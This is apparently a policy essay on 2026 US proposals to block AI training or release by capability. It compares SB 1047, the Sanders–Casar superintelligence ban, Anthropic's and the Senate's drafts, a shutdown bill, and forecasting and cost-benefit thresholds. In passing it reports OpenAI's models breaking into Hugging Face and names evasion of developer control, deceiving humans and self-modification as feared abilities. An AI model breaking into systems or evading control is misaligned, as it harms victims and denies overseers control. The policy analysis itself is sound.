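The best closed models are still ahead of open-weight ones. CAISI, the American government's centre for testing AI models, judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured the gap in general ability by finding the first public closed model to reach the same score as an open-weight one. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compared the length of the tasks that models can complete.

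| What the comparison measures | Open models | Months behind | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| General ability | Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best overall | About 3 | Raschka |
| General ability | Amazon Ergo, the best American one | About 6 | Raschka |
| General ability | Average of the leaders since January 2026 | 4 | Epoch AI |
| Length of tasks | Leading open models | 4.4 | Mozilla |
| Hacking | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 | AISI |
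| Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 | Epoch AI |

Developers may have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased models, as Raschka notes, so the gap to the best existing models is probably wider.

The gap between closed and open models limits how much a government gains by destroying one developer's model. Suppose a closed model crosses a legal line on hacking in January and an open model follows six months later. From July, anybody can download a model with the forbidden ability, even if the government has destroyed the January model. Defenders can use those six months to repair their software, which is one reason AISI measures the gap. AISI does not assume that open models will match the large jump in hacking ability of April 2026 after the same delay.

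A limit on possession would therefore have to stop companies from publishing such weights, and more companies now publish strong ones. Lambert (2026), in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, writes that without new models from Meta and the start-up Reflection, more than 20 Chinese open models would have been better than the best Western one. According to Mozilla, politicians in Washington debated a ban on open weights in 2026 and decided against it. The White House has a voluntary review of frontier models for hacking risks, but The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the review does not yet cover open models.

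Supporters of open weights argue that open models help defenders too. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's models broke in, and its chief executive, Clem Delangue, told The Next Web that the systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, a critic quoted in the same article, calls this overstated because a criminal gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. Both may be right about hacking, where the same skill serves attack and defence. The supporters' argument is weaker for biological weapons, since nobody can distribute a vaccine as quickly as a software update.

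### When is a ban on possession credible?

A government can enforce a ban on possession reasonably well against a single developer whose weights have never left a secure site. To do so, it needs a list of every copy from the first checkpoint onwards, because inspectors who arrive after a model has exceeded the capability limit cannot reconstruct where its weights have been. The law would therefore have to require that list, and the security to make it reliable, before training starts. The government can then order deletion, punish a false sworn statement, monitor the developer's chips and ban the developer from using the same training recipe again.

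Altering the model is an adequate substitute only while the developer controls access to it. Once someone steals the weights or the developer publishes them, the government can still prosecute people who use them and help potential victims protect themselves, but it can no longer remove the model. If an ability is too dangerous to leave the developer's control even once, the only safeguard is to prevent the model's theft, publication or training.

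## How do current proposals try to bind training by capability?

In 2026, American legislators, companies and campaigners proposed several rules that would let the government act against a model because of what it can do. Most would apply when a developer wants to use or release a finished model. Only the Sanders and Casar bill and an outline by Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, clearly cover training as well. Congress had passed none of them by early December.

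### California's first attempt

SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have imposed duties on developers before training began. It covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million of computing to train. Before starting, a developer would have had to protect the model against theft, be able to shut everything down, including the training run, and write a safety plan stating under what conditions it would order a shutdown.

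SB 1047 as first introduced went further. A developer that could not rule out hazardous capabilities in advance would have had to refrain from training while there was an unreasonable risk that somebody could use them to cause a catastrophe. Legislators later dropped that clause. The final version would have let a developer train and test a dangerous model, but not release it or use it for anything else if this created an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass deaths or a cyberattack that did $500 million of damage. It would therefore have restricted internal use because of a model's capabilities, which no American law now does.

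Legislators also weakened the penalties. In most cases, the state could have fined a developer only if a breach had caused harm or posed an imminent risk to public safety. Anthropic had asked for less enforcement before any harm occurred, and eventually judged that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks.

In his veto message, Newsom objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, although small specialised ones might be just as dangerous. He feared it would give the public a "false sense of security". He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system would be used in a high-risk setting. His point about size is a fair criticism of any compute threshold. But a law based on settings would restrain training even less than one based on capabilities, because a general-purpose model has no particular setting until people use it.

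### A ban on building superintelligence

The Sanders and Casar bill combines compute and capability. According to Stan's *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (2026), the bill would immediately stop work on systems trained with 10^25 or more operations until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. After that, any company that built or sold advanced AI would need a charter from the department. Companies would also have to submit plans before development and get final approval before public deployment, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

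Superintelligence itself would remain illegal. The bill would also ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which Casar said include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify their own functions. Like the warning line in Osprey's training, the precursor ban would stop a developer well before its model reached the ability that legislators fear most.

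*Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that developers would have to give the department complete access to their digital and physical infrastructure, including data centres. The department's head could change the definition of "advanced" AI as the technology improved. Some power of this kind is probably necessary, because increasingly capable models would fall below a fixed threshold as training became more efficient.

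Sanders and Casar's bill could also restrain training through its penalties, which would apply to anyone who "attempts to violate or circumvent" the pauses and prohibitions. In American criminal law, an attempt generally requires intent to commit the crime and a substantial step towards it. If a company started a training run that its internal plans described as an effort to build superintelligence, prosecutors could argue that it had already broken the law. They would need the company's documents, but not a forecast of what the model would be able to do. The Chemical Weapons Convention similarly bans programmes based on their purpose.

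Several leading companies have openly named superintelligence as their goal, so evidence of an attempt to build it might be easy to find at first, but they would presumably stop putting that goal in writing. A company that wanted a better programming assistant and accidentally produced a superintelligent system would not have attempted to build one, so prosecutors would have to show that the finished system met the definition of superintelligence.

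### Powers to block a finished model

In June 2026, Anthropic proposed a federal framework that would cover models capable enough to pose catastrophic risks, with revenue and spending thresholds to capture very large developers. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* supports letting officials stop or discourage the release of any model that carries a "significant risk of catastrophic harm", but opposes giving regulators sweeping powers.

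The confidential draft bill that Politico obtained in October was narrower. According to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026), independent evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would periodically assess a developer and its frontier models. They would have to tell the department within 72 hours of finishing the assessment if they found that a model could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause at least $1 billion of damage, through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or evasion of its developer's control. The department would then take its evidence to a federal judge in Washington, who would decide whether to stop the release. No other federal agency could suspend the model's development, deployment or internal use.

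The proposal also required the risk to be imminent. Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026) reports that critics called the proposal autocratic and said it let technology companies set acceptable body counts. The criticism is partly unfair, since the figures resemble those in California's SB 53 and any threshold leaves some harm below it. A company whose model killed 49 people could still face lawsuits and prosecution. The imminence requirement is a more serious weakness, because a government may have good evidence that a model is dangerous long before anyone is about to use it to cause harm.

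Republican senators John Thune and Ted Cruz and Democratic senator Amy Klobuchar have been negotiating a different bill (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). It would require developers of the most capable models to design them with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. By mid-September, the negotiators had published no text and still disagreed about who should run the safety tests.

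Both plans involve a court. Under the Senate plan, the model would normally stay off the market while the company challenged the decision, whereas under Anthropic's draft, the government would have to persuade the judge before it could stop the release.

In July, after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, members of both parties introduced a bill to create what newspapers called a kill switch. Baeza Garcia (2026), in *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*, reports that the government could shut down or restrict risky models. According to Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*, the Department of Homeland Security could order the shutdown of systems it deemed capable of causing "catastrophic harm". This is a capability-based limit because the department could act on what a system could do, before it caused that harm. But the order could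 only apply to a system that already exists, and shutting it down would not delete its weights.

The newest proposal is the *AI Threat Prevention Act*, a model bill of 4 December by Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns against extreme risks from technology. It would require independent safety tests before anyone used or deployed AI systems that could pose such risks, and would ban the most dangerous systems. Because it covers use as well as deployment, it could apply to models that developers use only internally.

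### Amodei's outline

About six weeks after Politico published Anthropic's draft, Amodei proposed a stronger law. Anthropic had long favoured compulsory risk assessments for commercially released models. Amodei now wants an assessment when a developer begins to train a frontier model or use it internally, and would let the government block the training or internal use. He also calls for outside testing and auditing, a waiting period before developers use much stronger models for AI research, and evaluators who work inside the companies with nearly as much access as employees. Anthropic has already begun working with such evaluators.

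Amodei considers a general pause infeasible and undesirable. He believes developers can build AI safely if they are careful and slow down at the most dangerous stage. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, doubts this. He accepts that careful management solves most of the problems of today's systems, but thinks even the practices Anthropic holds up as an example are "woefully inadequate" for superintelligence.

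This disagreement affects what a law should require. If careful developers can make superintelligence safe, a regulator can allow training runs by developers who meet certain conditions. If nobody knows how to make it safe, the regulator has no useful conditions to set, and a ban makes more sense.

### The proposals compared

The table treats the three main parts of the Sanders and Casar bill separately, because they forbid different acts.

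| Proposal | Act forbidden | When | Evidence | Who decides | Who must prove what |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, final version (vetoed) | Training without precautions; use or release at unreasonable risk | Before training; before use or release | Compute, cost and the developer's tests | Developer, then a court if the state sues | State must prove a breach |
| Sanders and Casar: pause | Work on systems trained with 10^25 or more operations | At once, until new rules exist | Compute | Congress sets the threshold | Prosecutors must prove the compute |
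| Sanders and Casar: charter | Building or selling advanced AI without approval | Before development and before deployment | Plans and model reviews | Department of AI | Developer must satisfy the department |
| Sanders and Casar: permanent ban | Developing or deploying superintelligence | Any stage | Capabilities, or intent for an attempt | Department of AI, and courts for penalties | Government must prove that the system fits the definition, or the attempt |
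| Anthropic's draft | Releasing a model a judge has blocked | After an evaluator's report | Independent evaluation | Federal judge | Commerce Department must show an imminent catastrophic risk |
| Senate negotiators' draft | Releasing a model the government has blocked | Before release | Safety tests | Government, then a court if challenged | Company must challenge the decision |
| July shutdown bill | Running a system after a shutdown order | Once a system exists | Finding that it could cause catastrophic harm | Homeland Security | Homeland Security must make the finding |
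| Future of Life Institute's model bill | Using or deploying an untested system; the most dangerous systems altogether | Before use or deployment | Independent tests | Law sets the ban, testers supply the results | Developer must have the system tested |
| Amodei's outline | Training or internal use that the government has blocked | When either begins | Risk assessment and outside tests | Government | Developer must assess the risk |

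Anton Leicht, who warned that companies could game limits on compute, divides plans for slowing AI into input limits, safety gates and speed limits. An input limit caps a resource such as compute. A safety gate stops a developer at a certain point until the developer meets a condition, and a speed limit restricts how fast capabilities may grow.

The Sanders and Casar pause is an input limit, and the charter that follows it is a safety gate. Anthropic's draft also has a gate, but it allows work to proceed unless the government persuades a judge to block it. Amodei's proposal combines gates at several stages with a waiting period, which acts as a speed limit. The permanent ban on superintelligence and the July shutdown power do not fit these categories well, since the ban sets no condition that could be met and a shutdown order works more like an emergency brake.

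A gate, like an input limit, can apply on the first day of training, but only if its condition is something officials can check that early, such as the developer's security or the results of its last model.

### Could any of them stop Osprey?

Osprey gains the ability to break into well-defended networks on day 41 of its 90-day run, and its developer finds out on day 57. If the run uses 5 × 10^25 operations, SB 1047 would not have covered it, because that is below the bill's threshold of 10^26. Even if the bill had covered the run, only the developer's own plan would have determined whether training stopped on day 57.

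The Sanders and Casar pause would prevent the run from starting if the developer obeyed. Enforcement might be weakest at this stage, because the department that will inspect data centres would still be hiring. Prosecutors would have to rely on other agencies, whistleblowers and the difficulty of hiding a site that large. The pause would not cover Wren, which matches the best models at hacking, because it took only 8 × 10^24 operations to train.

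Once operating, the department would see Osprey's plan before training and could follow the tests on each checkpoint. Casar did not mention hacking among the precursor characteristics, but the department would have to supervise the removal of a model's ability to carry out unauthorised cyberattacks. Its officials could therefore intervene around day 57, though they would then face the difficulties of removing an ability from a trained model.

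A court ruling under Anthropic's draft would probably come too late to stop the training run. Suppose an independent evaluator tests the day-50 copy of Osprey, finishes on day 57 and reports on day 60. If the Commerce Department takes three weeks to prepare its case and the judge takes two more to decide, the ruling comes on day 95, after the run has ended. The ruling could still stop a release a month later, but the developer could argue that harm is not imminent while Osprey is still in its laboratory, and might win.

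A procedure that takes five weeks to act on a test result is an example of the slowness that Amodei attributes to political institutions in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. Homeland Security could probably move faster under the July bill because it would issue the order itself, but someone would have to report the result to it. It is also unclear whether a half-trained checkpoint would count as a system.

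Under the Future of Life Institute's bill, Osprey's developer could finish training it but could not use it without independent tests. If staff used an early snapshot, as Anthropic's did with Claude Opus 4.6, testers might have to examine that snapshot while training continued. The developer could avoid this by not letting staff use the model until training ended.

Amodei's plan has a better chance of stopping the run partway, because an evaluator inside the company would learn the result on day 57, at the same time as the staff. The government could then block further training as soon as it had reviewed the evidence.

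A capability limit might even apply before training starts, based on tests of the developer's previous model. Suppose the legal limit is 175 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and the developer's best model scores 166. At the recent pace of 14 points a year, a successor six months later would score about 173. With a forecast error of 4 points, the chance that it crosses the limit is about 31%. Either the developer or the government would have to decide whether that chance is too high.

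### How sure should the government be?

The answer depends on what each mistake would cost. Let p be the chance that a model, if its developer builds and uses it, causes harm L, and let B be the benefit if it does not. Blocking the model gives up (1 − p) × B on average and avoids p × L, so it is worthwhile when

p > B / (B + L).

The table shows the result for several values.

| Harm (L) | Benefit (B) | Block if the chance of harm exceeds |
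|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | $5 billion | 83% |
| $50 billion | $5 billion | 9.1% |
| $1 trillion | $5 billion | 0.5% |
| $1 trillion | $50 billion | 4.8% |

Suppose a model that crosses the line has a one-in-ten chance of causing the harm. The planned model then has a 3.1% chance of causing it. If the harm would be $1 trillion, the government should block the model if its benefit would be $5 billion, but not if it would be $50 billion.

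Critics of a ban think more capable AI would bring very large benefits. Daniel Castro, president of the technology think tank ITIF, called banning advances in AI "a profound mistake" because more capable systems could speed up medical breakthroughs, raise productivity and lower costs for families (ITIF, 2026). People who fear human extinction would put L far above $1 trillion, and if L is large enough, even a very large benefit doesn't change the answer.

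A judge in a civil case usually asks whether something is more likely than not. By that standard, the model with a 3.1% chance would go ahead in every row, including the one where blocking it is clearly right. Anthropic's draft also requires the risk to be imminent, which makes the government's task harder. That requirement suits a danger that is already visible, such as an escaped model attacking hospitals, but not a forecast about an untrained model.

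A permit system has the opposite problem. If the developer had to show that the chance of a trillion-dollar disaster was below 0.5%, today's forecasts would rarely be good enough, and the department might refuse nearly every frontier training run. Legislators could allow for this by requiring less proof for a short delay than for a permanent ban. For example, the government might need to show only a 1% risk to stop a run for 30 days while experts tested a checkpoint, but a much higher risk to ban it permanently.

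### Would anyone know what is illegal?

The Sanders and Casar bill defines superintelligence vaguely. The sponsors' summary covers systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, but Stan describes the bill text as covering a system that beats people in most domains or tasks. A model could easily meet one description and not the other.

The difference already matters because the sponsors' summary might describe a product that was on sale when the plan was announced. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, the same day Sanders announced the plan. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the model could be powerful enough to qualify as AGI. If so, the summary might cover Astra, provided AGI means matching people at most mental work.

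The precursor characteristics are no clearer, since a program that bluffs at poker deceives humans and an agent that rewrites its own instructions modifies its functions. American courts can strike down a criminal law that is too vague for ordinary people to know what it forbids, and they would look closely at a law that carries 20 years in prison.

Supporters can answer that the new department would publish precise tests, and that the pause depends on a number any developer can calculate. A broad definition also covers systems nobody has thought of, just as the Chemical Weapons Convention covered Novichoks before its members listed them. But precise tests would encourage developers to aim just below the limit, so the department would probably need both the tests and the broad definition, with prison terms only for deliberate breaches of the precise limits.

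### Who could abuse the power?

A department that can redefine "advanced" AI, enter every data centre and withhold a charter could put a company out of business. A president could use that power to punish a company that criticised the government or to protect one that donated to a campaign. The danger grows if the government also wants the most capable models for its own use.

Anthropic's draft guards against government abuse of power by requiring officials to persuade a judge. But a government can also abuse its power by doing nothing. If the Commerce Department alone could bring a case and its head opposed regulation, no other agency could step in. Letting a second agency or the evaluators ask the judge to act would be a better safeguard.

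Companies may also shape the rules to suit themselves. When Amodei first called for a government power to block models, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted accusations that his company wanted to lock in its dominance. Fixed costs favour large developers. A permit that cost $20 million to prepare would add about 2% to the cost of Osprey's $900 million run but 20% to that of a $100 million run. Anthropic's revenue and spending thresholds would exempt the smallest companies, but not a well-funded newcomer.

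Casar, a critic of the industry, says in a statement from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders that cutting-edge AI is less regulated than the average food truck. He also told reporters that no other industry operates on voluntary commitments based on its own tolerance for risk. Anthropic's experience partly supports him. It dropped its promise to stop training dangerous models partly because competitors would continue, and a law that bound every American developer would remove that concern about domestic competitors.

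Some employees of AI companies agree that legal intervention is needed. Cappelletti quotes Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind speaking only for himself, who thinks the most likely outcome of the current path is "an existential catastrophe for humanity". Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the bill's sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but did not support the bill, telling Roll Call that he wanted a more measured approach.

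### What if China carries on?

The bill would start a compulsory American pause without waiting for an international agreement. Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the technology industry, oppose this. President Trump told the United Nations in September that "whoever wins superintelligence wins". The bill would also direct the government to seek international agreements and use export controls to prevent others from developing superintelligence.

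The length of the pause matters. The Department of Education opened about six and a half months after President Carter signed the law creating it in October 1979, but it mostly took over existing programmes. A Department of AI would have to recruit scarce experts and then write its rules, and major federal rules often take a year or more. An 18-month pause would be longer than the year or so that the AI Futures Project thinks China would need to catch up.

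Amodei also says authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. But he thinks the United States has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions, and Mowshowitz agrees. Both support stricter controls on chips. On this view, a gate that delays one training run by a few weeks does little harm, while a general pause could end the US lead. The argument is weaker if, as Scholz thinks, superintelligence would probably be a catastrophe whoever built it. A lead would then be useful mainly for persuading China to stop as well.

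### The next Congress

*Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that Democrats will take control of both chambers in January 2027. Some of them want to start with a pause and a ban on superintelligence, but Wilkins thinks it is unclear whether the moderates will agree. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes a "chilly reception" for Amodei's ideas outside his own company.

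Any bill that Congress has not passed by early January will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Trump has resisted regulation and prefers voluntary commitments. Overriding a veto would take two-thirds of each chamber, including many Republicans. A law in 2027 is therefore more likely to resemble the Senate negotiators' draft, which leading Republicans support and which would govern release.
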